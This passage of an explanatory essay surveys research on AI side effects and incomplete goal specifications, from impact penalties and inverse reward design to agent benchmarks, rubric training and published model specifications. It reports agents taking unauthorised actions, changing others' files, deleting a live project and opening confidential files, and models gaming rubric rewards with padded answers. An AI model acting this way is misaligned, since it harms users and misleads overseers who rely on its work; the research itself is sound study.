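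Turner and colleagues suggest a way to get suitable goals without listing harms. Designers could train a robot to handle vases, then to clean, then to use the factory's equipment, and keep what it has learned as auxiliary goals for a more ambitious job. The robot would then receive a penalty for breaking vases, making a mess or damaging machines. This seems the most promising approach, but it protects only what the earlier jobs involved.

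In a passage quoted in the same discussion, Rohin Shah doubted that one measure could avoid relying on human values, prevent every catastrophe and still leave the agent useful. Choosing auxiliary goals from ordinary work makes the measure rely somewhat more on human values but leaves the agent more useful.

### Many small steps

An agent might also do in small steps what the penalty would prevent it from doing at once. Whether this works depends on the formula. Suppose there is one auxiliary goal, and doing nothing leaves its value unchanged. Under the scaled formula, an action that raises the value from 1 to 10 carries a penalty of 9λ. About 231 increases of 1% reach the same value with a total penalty of only about 2.3λ, because the scale that divides each change grows with the value. A fall from 1 to 0.1 carries a penalty of 0.9λ in one step and about 2.3λ in steps of 1%. So the scaled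 formula penalizes destruction more when it is gradual, but penalizes gradual gains in power less. The SafeLife version doesn't scale the penalty, so the gain carries a total penalty of 9λ either way.

Another problem is that a completed plan can change a lot even when no single step does. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, argues that developers can find and exclude individual harmful actions, but can't be sure that a sequence of thousands or millions of optimised actions is safe. He proposes limiting how long agents may act on their own, and extending the limit only after shorter sequences have proved to carry very low risk.

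Lindner and colleagues would instead change the simulation. It currently assumes that the agent takes one action and then stops, so a robot that jumps appears unable to prepare for its landing. If the simulation followed the agent's actual plan, the penalty could reflect harm that takes several steps to cause. The agent would still have to predict the results of its plan correctly.

### What the agent cannot see

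The agent calculates the penalty from its own view of the world, which may leave out some side effects. Osogami thinks this makes existing impact measures hard to apply outside simple environments. His own proposal requires only a record of the agent's actions. Turner and colleagues had not tested attainable utility preservation on agents with a partial view.

One benefit of limited perception is that an agent that can't see air molecules will treat all their arrangements alike, as people do. But as Krakovna pointed out, it might also fail to notice a poisonous gas.

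A missing fact in the agent's world model is just as serious. A coding agent that doesn't know a folder contains links will predict that deleting the folder leaves every auxiliary goal as attainable as before. Its penalty will then be zero, however heavily the penalty is weighted, even if one of the goals is to keep the live project running. Naiff and Goel also warn that an agent could gain by distorting its own model, because if it falsely believed that its actions change little, it could pursue its task without a penalty.

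### Side effects of language-model agents

An agent in a grid can learn by trial and error how well it could pursue each auxiliary goal after each action. A language model working in someone's email account can't safely learn this way, and recent studies of such agents mostly measure side effects more directly. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of the runs, the agent took an action the user had not authorised, such as writing to the wrong recipient. The rate was 38.8% for ambiguous tasks and 8.4% for the others. Among models that completed similar shares of their tasks, it varied by a factor of 4.7. These rates count unauthorised actions rather than lost possibilities, so they would exclude a disastrous deletion that the user had authorised.

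Agents can also harm third parties by helping one another. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) studies agents that share files and are supposed to send changes to each other's files through a reviewer. When the reviewer is unavailable, one agent may change its own file as a favour to another and break the work of an absent team. On the paper's own benchmark, agents did each other favours in 58.8% of runs. In tasks set up as traps, 43.7% of the completed favours harmed the absent team, although a safe way to help always existed. The researchers could count the damage because they had written hidden tests for it, whereas auxiliary goals are meant for harms nobody has thought to test for.

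## Inferring or asking for what was left out

Penalties on change protect either everything equally or only what someone's auxiliary goals happen to cover. An agent would not need such general caution if it knew which changes its principal objects to. It can find some evidence of this in the goal it was given, the state of its environment, and the customs of the people around it, and it can also ask.

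### The stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer, Alice, who is building a robot to reach a target across dirt and grass. She writes a reward function for getting there quickly and staying off the grass where possible. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice never considered. Whatever value her function gives lava is therefore an accident, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive into it. The paper proposes that the robot should treat the function as evidence of what Alice wants, and take into account that she wrote it with particular surroundings in mind.

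Let w be a candidate for her true reward, written as a list of weights on features such as the number of grass squares crossed. Let w̃ be the reward she wrote and M̃ the training environment she had in mind. A robot that pursues w̃ in M̃ will meet each feature a certain number of times on average, and φ̃ is the list of those averages. The method assumes that Alice is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she truly likes in M̃. By Bayes' rule,

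P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w),

where P(w) is the probability of w before the robot sees her reward, β is how good she is at designing rewards, and Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every reward she could have written.

Suppose she has only two rewards to choose from (the numbers are invented). One sends the robot along 12 squares of dirt, and the other along 10 squares, five of them grass. She loses 1 point for each step. If she also loses 2 points for each square of grass, the routes are worth −12 and −20 to her. If she doesn't mind grass, they are worth −12 and −10. With β at 1, she would write the reward that avoids grass 99.97% of the time in the first case and 12% of the time in the second. A robot that started out undecided and received this reward should now be 89% sure that she minds grass. But neither route contains lava, so every weight on lava is as probable as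 it was before.

A robot that is uncertain about the value of lava may still cross it if it maximises average reward. Suppose each step scores −1, and a square of lava adds −10, 0 or +10 with equal probability. The robot can take 10 squares of dirt or a shortcut of six squares, two of them lava. Lava adds 0 on average, so the robot takes the shortcut, which averages −6, over the dirt route, which scores −10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot judge each route by the worst reward in a sample of plausible ones. The shortcut then scores −26, so the robot takes the dirt route.

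"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on maps with 5% lava, using a reward written for maps with none. The robot reliably avoided the lava when it had a separate indicator for each terrain. It also did well with only 50 raw measurements per square and no indicator for lava. The task became much harder when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because it had no label for lava and sometimes chose "target". A coding agent could have the same difficulty if its description of the disk lists a directory junction as an ordinary folder, since nothing about the junction would look unfamiliar.

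The robot is also cautious about good surprises, so it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The candidate rewards have to include the true one, or something close to it, and the robot has to solve many planning problems to compare them. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that the method does not scale to large, complex settings. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the robot will need to use its uncertainty to ask the designer further questions.

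### What an intact vase reveals

People leave evidence of their preferences in the places where they live. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) considers a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in the way. Alice has walked through the room many times and the vase is still intact, so she has probably taken care not to break it.

Suppose that a person who didn't care about the vase would knock it over on half of her trips, and a person who cared never would. One trip that leaves it intact favours caring by 2 to 1, and ten trips favour it by 1,024 to 1. The robot does this calculation for all the features at once. If θ is a possible set of Alice's preferences and s₀ is the state in which the robot finds the world, then

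p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ),

where the sum covers every history τ that ends in s₀. The robot looks for the θ that makes the present state most likely, starting from a mild assumption about which preferences are plausible. It then adds the result to the reward for its assigned task.

Shah and colleagues compared this with two penalties on change in a set of small grid worlds.

| Agent | Vase on Alice's route | Toy train | Apples | Battery, easy | Battery, hard | Vase away from Alice's route |
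|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reward only | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Penalty on differences from the start | Passes | Fails | Fails | Partly | Fails | Passes |
| Relative reachability | Passes | Passes | Fails | Partly | Fails | Passes |
| Preferences inferred from the state | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

In the train world, a toy train runs around a track and breaks if the agent steps on it. An agent penalized for changes broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. In the apple world, the stated reward is zero, but the robot infers that Alice wants more apples because the basket already holds two. In the battery worlds, the train will stop unless the robot uses up a battery that nobody can replace. Penalties for changes discourage using the battery, so the robot uses it only if the penalties are small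 and the stated goal includes keeping the train running. A robot that infers what Alice wants sees that one battery is gone and the train is still running, so it supplies another.

The robot failed to avoid the vase in the last world because Alice's route never took her near it, so the vase would have survived whether she cared about it or not. The robot did avoid this vase when it didn't know where she had started, because it had to consider every starting point, and from some of them her shortest route would have broken the vase.

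The robot also has to guess how long Alice has been active. If it assumes too short a time, it can infer little from the state. If it assumes too long, it still learns what to avoid, but it may conclude that someone who picked only two apples in all that time doesn't want apples. Shah and colleagues also question whether a robot should act on tasks it has inferred, since it might do them instead of the task Alice set.

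These worlds had known physics and hand-picked features. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both with learned models and reproduced a simulated robot's skill from a single state. The method can still miss things that people value but did nothing to preserve, and Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere. Computer files raise a similar problem because, unlike a vase that people must walk around in a busy room, they survive until somebody deletes them. An old log and the only copy of a family photograph may therefore look equally well cared for.

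### Learning from feedback

Users can tell an agent directly what they mind. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, keep the agent's existing task reward and add a penalty for side effects, which the agent learns after deployment. The agent can learn this penalty from people's approval, corrections or demonstrations, or by exploring. The designer also sets a slack, the most the agent may give up on its task to reduce side effects.

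Suppose a self-driving car's fastest route takes 10 minutes, and it is allowed 5 minutes of slack to avoid splashing pedestrians. It chooses the route that splashes the fewest people among those that take 15 minutes or less. If the only dry road takes 16 minutes, it drives through puddles. This rule suits side effects in the middle of the severity range that Saisubramanian and colleagues describe in their survey, and they advise against it where safety is at stake.

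The method reduced side effects in tests, but Saisubramanian and colleagues found that different kinds of feedback introduced different biases. A demonstration, for instance, shows one acceptable route but not which other routes do harm. Feedback also cannot prevent the first irreversible loss if it comes only after the agent has acted. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) also uses feedback to learn a penalty, but covers only immediate effects. That would exclude the damage if a robot left a door open and the wind knocked over a vase an hour later.

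Sometimes it is easier to change the surroundings. If a robot is going to push a dirty box across a room, its owner can cover the rug first. This works even if the robot cannot represent rugs, but the owner has to foresee the problem.

### Do people have a complete preference?

These methods generally assume that people have a true reward function and that the agent only needs to find it. Stuart Armstrong, who developed the low-impact proposal with Levinstein, objects that people may not have one. They may instead have many partial models of the world, and clear preferences within each model about familiar situations. Somebody would still have to combine these preferences into a complete one.

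In his example, an AI asks a man what he really wants. The man says he wants money, and confirms it when the AI checks. If the AI assumes that he knows his complete preference, it has no reason to ask anything else and starts maximising money. If it assumes that he has only partial models, it will ask about situations in which he has money without the things he associates with it, such as whether he would want to be rich if he could buy nothing and everyone despised him.

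The objection matters little for many everyday omissions. The woman who asked her nephew to clear out the garage already knew she wanted to keep her bicycle. The objection is more serious for the recommender, because few people have a settled view of how much diversity they would give up for better engagement, so the way an AI phrases its questions could influence the preference it is trying to discover.

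### Terms that courts and customs supply

People often make workable agreements without settling everything in advance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares reward functions to contracts, which economists and lawyers have long regarded as incomplete. Even a promise that looks complete, such as one to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, leaves out exceptions. The parties don't intend the seller to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas.

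Parties to a contract leave terms out because they cannot foresee everything, because drafting takes effort, or because no court could verify the facts. They may also expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find that reward designers leave things out for similar reasons, and conclude that wrongly specified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable.

"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" discusses a robot that breaks a vase while moving boxes. A human worker whose contract pays only for moving boxes will still walk round the vase, because the contract has implied terms. If she breaks the vase, her employer may charge her for it or dismiss her, other employers may hear about it, and she may feel ashamed. Courts and social norms decide what the missing terms are, and both sides know this when they make the agreement.

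An AI system would need to predict which actions the people around it would judge wrongful, and to treat that judgement as a loss. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think building in one community's values is as impossible as writing a complete contract. Breaking the vase may be right if the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need. But it may still be wrong if the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it would anger the gods and slow their recovery. People take hard cases to lawyers and courts, and the paper leaves open whether robots would need their own institutions.

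Predicting what people would approve of is probably much easier with language models than it looked in 2018, because they learn from an enormous amount of writing about the subject. It is less clear that they give these predictions enough weight, since o4-mini opened confidential files to everyone after warning that this was insecure. A human worker who ignored such a prediction could lose her wages and reputation, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield admit that these outside penalties are hard to transfer to an AI.

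According to the economics of ownership, if a contract can't cover an agent's most important decisions, the principal may do best to sell the agent the whole business, so that the agent bears all the consequences. The equivalent for an AI that tags photographs on a social network would be to reward it partly for the network's size, advertising revenue and public reputation. This would account for some of what a narrow goal omits, but only what eventually affects the business.

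Norms are little help in inferring private facts. The nephew could not have learned from court rulings or custom that his aunt planned to mend the bicycle, so he needed to ask.

### Choosing which question to ask

An agent that asks about everything is of little use. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) studies how to choose a few good questions. In its example, a person tells a robot to turn off a switch, and carpet, boxes and doors lie along the possible routes. The robot assumes it may not change any feature unless the person has said it may. It first looks for the best plan that changes only permitted features, and can then ask whether it may change some of the others.

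The robot asks the question whose largest possible regret is smallest, a rule called minimax regret. A question's regret is how much worse the robot does after hearing the answer than it would have done with the best question.

Suppose a robot's safe route takes 20 steps. Opening a door would shorten it to 14, crossing the carpet to 11, and both crossing the carpet and moving a box to 8. The robot may ask about one feature.

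| Question | Steps if the answer is yes | Steps if the answer is no | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| May I open the door? | 14 | 20 | 9 |
| May I cross the carpet? | 11 | 20 | 6 |
| May I move the box? | 20 | 20 | 9 |

The robot asks about the carpet. In the worst case, the person says no but would have let the robot open the door, which would have saved six steps. The fastest route requires moving the box, but permission to do that is useless by itself.

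Zhang and colleagues prove that their method finds a minimax-regret question. Their shorter account, *On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2018), reports that the method is much faster than a more exhaustive search and finds better questions than the best known shortcut. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* extends the work to cases in which the robot knows of no safe plan. The robot then tries to ask about as few features as possible until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. If it proves that none exists, it stops work, which would be a poor response if the task were urgent and the unavoidable damage slight.

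Regret can also be a better guide than the worst case that the lava robot uses. In tests reported in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), plans that minimised the largest regret came much closer to the best possible result than plans that maximised the worst value. An agent can also stop asking questions once the largest regret is small enough.

These methods all require a list of features. An agent that has never considered directory junctions might ask whether it may delete the old mirror folder. The developer would say yes, and the agent would delete the live project it links to.

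### Language-model agents that can ask

A language model can ask almost any question, so it does not need a fixed list, but it still has to notice that something is missing. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took tasks from three existing benchmarks and used a language model to find details to remove, favouring those that were important and hard to guess. They removed one or two from each request and ran agents on the result to see whether the omission mattered. This produced 285 incomplete requests. The agents could then question a simulated user, a language model that revealed only the missing details.

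The table gives results for 100 requests from MCP-Atlas, a test of how well agents use software tools. A model passed if at least one of its three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Full request (%) | Incomplete request, no questions (%) | Incomplete request, questions allowed (%) | Attempts with a question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 73 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 46 | 72 | 63 |
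| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39 | 71 | 73 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 | 50 |

Pu and colleagues chose tasks that the first three models could already do, and deliberately chose the incomplete requests so that every trial run had failed on half of them. The results therefore show how much performance models can recover by asking, but not how often everyday requests go wrong. No model got back to its score on the full requests.

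Asking more questions did not always bring a proportional gain. GPT-5.2 asked roughly 500 questions in its 300 attempts, about twice as many as Claude Opus 4.5, but improved by almost the same amount. Pu and colleagues also told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was very busy or that the user was waiting to answer. It asked 124 questions for the busy user, which raised its average score for partial progress by 16.7 points. It asked 266 for the waiting user, which raised the score by 25.6 points, so the additional questions added about half as much each.

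When models could ask questions while repairing real software, GPT-5.2 did so in 81% of attempts, and its pass rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of attempts, and its pass rate stayed at 79%. Gemini 3 Flash never asked, so answers cannot explain why its partial-progress score was 7 points higher when it had the option. That difference may be due to chance, as may some of the 4-to-7-point gains in pass rates on the third benchmark, a simulated company.

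Asking about missing constraints helped agents greatly in LHAW. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 36.7% to 77.5% on the MCP-Atlas requests that lacked them. But Huang and colleagues estimated that answers would have helped little in AM-Bench, because the agents so rarely asked. A constraint in LHAW is often a threshold or filter, such as what makes someone a "top" customer, and the agent produces the wrong list without it, whereas a constraint in AM-Bench is a prohibition, which the agent can break while producing a perfect result. LHAW is therefore weak evidence that agents would ask about missing prohibitions.

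In *AppWorld-UL*, Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 516 tasks in simulated versions of everyday apps such as Amazon and Spotify. Some requests were ambiguous, some were impossible as stated, and in others the user had asked the agent to check before going ahead if, for example, a price had risen. In one task, a user wants to order some things for his brother, who has sent the money but often forgets to mention items. The payment doesn't match the total, and an agent that points this out learns that the brother also wanted a shredder.

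The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded in 48.6% of tasks, and in 35.7% of those that combined two or three kinds of problem. To succeed, an agent had to ask every necessary question and get the right result. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 41.8% of tasks. It completed 78.1% when it received all the user's information at the start, 12.8% when the user refused to answer, and 85.3% of the original tasks, which needed no questions. Most of the difficulty therefore came from getting the missing information, but the interface also mattered. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in only 27.3% of tasks when it called the apps' functions directly instead of writing code.

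In the tasks that failed, agents asked only around 37% to 40% of the questions they needed to ask. Some didn't notice that information was missing. Others noticed but made up an answer, or asked so vaguely that the user couldn't help. Some received a useful reply but then forgot a requirement from the original request.

The simulated users were also unusually good at answering. Chen and colleagues found mistakes in only 4 of 312 replies. Unlike simulated users, real users might tire of questions and answer the twentieth of the day less carefully than the first, as happened with Claude Code's permission prompts.

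### Revising the goal during the work

A principal who can't state a complete goal at the start can also revise it as the work goes on. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add this to their model by letting the principal observe the world at regular intervals and then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the agent off. They assume the principal's utility has diminishing or constant returns and the limit on capacity has a correspondingly regular shape.

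Their positive results require an efficient agent, one that reduces an attribute the proxy omits only to raise one it includes. By Theorem 3, the proxy should include the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the extra utility per unit of capacity. If the proxy assigns these the same value as the principal does and treats the rest as fixed, any small efficient change that raises the proxy also raises true utility.

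In the recommender that starts with little revenue and engagement, utility is most sensitive to those two attributes, so the designers should begin with them. The designers keep the whole gain if they stop the system when all four attributes are equal, before optimizing the same proxy further starts to reduce utility.

They have to check often enough to catch that moment. Proposition 4 guarantees improvement if the agent cannot leave the region where Theorem 3 holds before the next check. For instance, if the feed can move by at most 0.1 a day and the designers check it weekly, the region has to extend at least 0.7 in every direction.

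The guarantee can stop holding before utility reaches its maximum. Suppose the proxy can include only two attributes, and revenue, engagement and diversity are all at 3 while well-being is at 8.54. Three attributes tie for the highest sensitivity, so no two are more sensitive than the rest. Proposition 5 solves this by also requiring the agent to keep every unmentioned attribute fixed. The principal then always includes the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one, and the agent trades one for the other.

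| Step | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8.54 | 17.5 |
| Trade well-being for revenue | 6.40 | 3 | 3 | 6.40 | 18.8 |
| Trade revenue for engagement | 5 | 5 | 3 | 6.40 | 19.4 |
| Trade well-being for diversity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process converges to the best possible result. But the principal has to know which attributes matter most at each check, including those that nobody could measure well enough to put in the goal. The agent must also let people change its goal. And trades like those in the table depend on being able to restore whatever the agent has reduced, which is possible for diversity in a feed but not for deleted files without a backup.

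The guarantee holds only if the agent is assumed to be efficient. An inefficient agent might raise a mentioned attribute by 0.01 a day while lowering an unmentioned one by 100. The proxy still rises, so the goal does not penalize this. However soon the principal first checks, some agent could already have wasted enough to leave the principal worse off. By Proposition 3, the most a principal can guarantee is a gain of zero, by switching the agent off immediately.

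If the developer's account of the September deletion is accurate, the script was inefficient in this sense. Erasing the live project did not help update the mirror, and the deletion finished in 103 seconds, before anyone could have revised the request.

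## Writing fuller specifications

If nobody can revise a request before the damage is done, more of it has to be right at the start. A principal who notices a missing attribute can add it as a term in the reward, a rule the agent may not break, an objective ranked against others, or a principle in ordinary language. These additions can lead to different actions even when they express the same wish.

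### Four ways to add what was forgotten

Suppose an administrator tells an agent to free space on a server and gives it one point per gigabyte freed. She forgets to mention files that have no backup. The agent has three plans.

| Plan | Space freed | Files lost that had no backup |
|---|---|---|
| A. Delete everything over a year old | 100 GB | 40 |
| B. Delete old files that look like duplicates | 70 GB | 2 |
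| C. Delete temporary files only | 30 GB | 0 |

The agent chooses plan A, but the administrator would have preferred B. She could correct the goal in several ways. The last column of the next table is for a bigger server, where each plan frees ten times as much space but loses the same number of files.

| Correction | Choice on this server | Choice on the bigger server |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract 5 points per lost file | B | A |
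| Forbid any such loss | C | C |
| Put space first, with an allowed loss of 35 GB | B | A |
| Put files first, with an allowed loss of 2 files | B | B |

If a specification gives a harm a fixed weight, a large enough gain will still outweigh it. On the first server, any weight between about 0.8 and 20 leads the agent to choose plan B. On the bigger one, plan A scores 1,000 − 200 = 800 and plan B only 700 − 10 = 690, so the agent chooses plan A and destroys 40 files under the same rule that protected most of them on the first server.

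A hard constraint against losing files applies however much the agent could gain by breaking it. But it also stops the agent from giving up two worthless files to gain 40 more gigabytes, and if every plan involved losing a file, the agent could do nothing.

Ranked objectives work like the slack that Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein give a self-driving car. The agent may fall short of the best result on the first objective, up to the allowed loss, if that improves the second. The order of the objectives matters a lot. If space comes first, an allowed loss of 35 GB is generous on one server and negligible on the other. If files come first, the loss can never exceed two files, but the agent would lose both to gain a single gigabyte.

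The administrator could instead write, "Free up some space, but don't cause trouble for anyone who relies on this server." Nobody can calculate which plan the agent would choose under this instruction. It might choose B, or it might ask about the two files.

Now suppose plan B also signs 300 customers out of the company's website, because it deletes the files that keep them logged in. None of the four formal corrections includes customers, so the agent chooses as before, and the hard constraint protects them only by accident. The written sentence doesn't mention customers either, but it covers them if the agent notices what the files are for. That protection isn't guaranteed, since the agent may not notice, or may decide that logging in again is no trouble.

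### Training on lists of criteria

Developers have tried to get some of the advantages of both by writing a list of criteria in ordinary language, called a rubric, and turning it into a score. According to *Rubric Dropout* (2026), rubrics were first used to evaluate free-form text and later to train models. One of the first systems of this kind, Rubrics as Rewards, appeared in 2025. *MetaRubric* (2026) lists several later systems, some of which generate criteria automatically.

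The usual method gives each criterion i a weight wᵢ. A judge, which is itself a language model, reads an answer and sets sᵢ to 1 if the answer meets the criterion and to 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

R = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where the lower sum covers only positive weights. Criteria for things to avoid can have negative weights. Further training then pushes the model towards answers with a higher R. People can read such a reward line by line, which they can't do with a reward function fitted to thousands of comparisons. It is still a proxy objective, and the weights are still prices.

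In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medical questions in this way and scored it on two sets of criteria from HealthBench, a test made of medical conversations. The first set is specific to each conversation and resembles the rubrics used in training. Practising clinicians wrote the second set, which was not used in training. It covers whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user.

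| Model | Criteria like those in training | Clinicians' criteria left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| After rubric training | 32.1 | 26.0 |

A developer who looked only at the first column would report an improvement. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever," the trained model produced almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria for that case, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long text. Two judges that compared pairs of medical answers without a rubric also favored the untrained model, one in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%. All these judges were language models, so the result shows which medical answers strong models rate highly, and no clinician checked the outcome for patients.

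The researchers identified the incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measuring the change in reward. Naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by only 0.3 points, because no criterion forbade it. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points. A model could therefore get a higher reward by naming an extra item, even if it left out the most important advice.

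### Is the list too short, or is the sum wrong?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the problem to adding up points for individual criteria. It proposes sorting the criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies or deciding where to send the patient, and giving credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it.

Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria. A model meets the hard one, getting the urgent decision right, 20% of the time and each of the two easy ones 50% of the time. If the reward is a weighted sum, raising any one of these rates by 50 percentage points adds one sixth of the maximum reward. If the reward is instead 1 when all three criteria are met and 0 otherwise, and the chances are independent, the expected reward starts at 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. Raising an easy criterion to 100% increases it to 0.10, while raising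 the hard one to 70% increases it to 0.175, so the same 50-point improvement now adds more reward on the hard criterion.

Grouping the original criteria without changing their wording raised the score on the clinicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9. The full method, which also rewrote the groups and added a failure clause to each, reached 36.8. A failure clause is a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains. Making the answers 42% shorter without changing the sum gave a score of 27.1, so length alone did not cause the improvement.

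The better sum recovered somewhat more than a third of the drop, but 36.8 is still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Because the groups are added together, extra material still raised the total, and the answers remained about three times as long as before training.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) may explain some of the rest. The researchers trained another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a judge that agreed with a panel of three frontier models on about 92% of medical criteria. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the medical prompts, but without it, the panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

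About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. Mahmoud and colleagues think this imbalance is hard to avoid, because a rubric author can list the facts an answer should include but not all the ways it could mislead or go off topic. Their evidence is correlational, and they trained each version only once.

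In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the score on unlisted qualities also fell in science and dialogue, but it rose by 16 points in writing, and the researchers do not know why.

Several teams are trying to repair the rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* scores a random subset of the criteria at each step, which makes it harder for a model to specialise in the easy ones. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects before training begins, and *MetaRubric* revises criteria as the model's errors appear. Unlike random dropout, revision can add a missing criterion, but only after a person or a model has recognised a bad answer as bad.

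### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The longest specifications for current models are written in prose. OpenAI published a new version of its specification, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm now includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions.

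Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the principle "Control and communicate side effects" has moved from root level, the highest, to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. He regrets the change, though he cites the view of Anthropic's model Claude Opus that it makes no practical difference. Another rule, still at root level, requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. That rule would matter for an agent that deletes a live database because it believes it is working on a copy.

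The new version also covers in more detail what people leave unsaid. The model should follow both the letter and the spirit of a request, check with users who might regret the request on reflection, and not get around a prohibition by delegating the work. But OpenAI says a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants would be replacing that person's judgement with its own. The model may therefore raise a consequence the user overlooked, but it should not treat a decision it predicts the user will make as one the user has already made.

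Some of these ideas are not new. In an earlier version, OpenAI (2025) told the model to work out which actions depended most on its assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask questions where appropriate. In March 2026, OpenAI said agents were expected to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their real-world effects.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally favours "good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures". The company's reason, quoted in Fortune (2026), is that models have to apply broad principles to show good judgement in new situations. Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to write any necessary rules itself, and to find the best action in cases that rules "might fail to anticipate". The constitution also lists factors for Claude to weigh, including how likely, severe and reversible a harm would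 be.

Neither OpenAI's Model Spec nor Anthropic's constitution is evidence of how a model behaves. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the constitution.

A principle that is fully written out can also be missing from a model's training. Anthropic investigated why Claude 4 models misbehaved in tests where they acted as agents, and concluded that the main cause was a gap in their safety training. That training consisted overwhelmingly of ordinary chat and included no examples of tool use, which had been enough for models that mostly talked. In addition, a model can apply a rule about side effects only to the side effects it predicts.

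### Can AI find the gaps?

A model might help by pointing out what is missing from a specification before anyone acts on it. *SLR-Eval* (2026) tests this on 58 design proposals for large open-source projects, including Linux, Python and Kubernetes. Each agent received the first draft of a proposal, the project's code and earlier proposals, and had to list the draft's deficiencies and suggest revisions. The researchers compared its list with the problems that the project's own experts had raised in public review.

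In one Kubernetes proposal, an application could divide its processes into groups, and each group would start only when all its members had the resources they needed. The proposal didn't specify whether one group could start if another group in the same application couldn't. Engineers could have implemented the text faithfully and still disagreed about what the system should do.

Omissions made up 58% of the deficiencies that experts found. On average, agents satisfied only 22.8% of the criteria about omissions, their lowest rate for any of the four kinds of deficiency. They were better at spotting contradictions and ambiguities, which leave some trace in the text.

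That 22.8% is an average over 23 agents, many of them built on small or inexpensive models. The best, Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest effort setting, scored 0.447 out of 1 on the whole benchmark, compared with 0.27 at a lower setting, so more thinking helped this model considerably. Across all agents, 35.6% of the criteria were never satisfied. But the standard is severe. A typical proposal drew 94 comments from 15 reviewers, and to score 1 an agent would have to match all the reviewers combined, which no single reviewer had to do. Agents also received no credit for real problems that the experts overlooked.

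Even when agents correctly identified a deficiency, they satisfied only 47% of the criteria for repairing it.

The opposite approach is to look for gaps in finished work. In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined programs that had passed all the tests in five coding benchmarks. Their system, TestJack, writes new tests for requirements that the original tests may not cover. A new test counts against a program only if the benchmark's reference solution passes it, the program fails it, and a second agent confirms that the task requires the tested behaviour.

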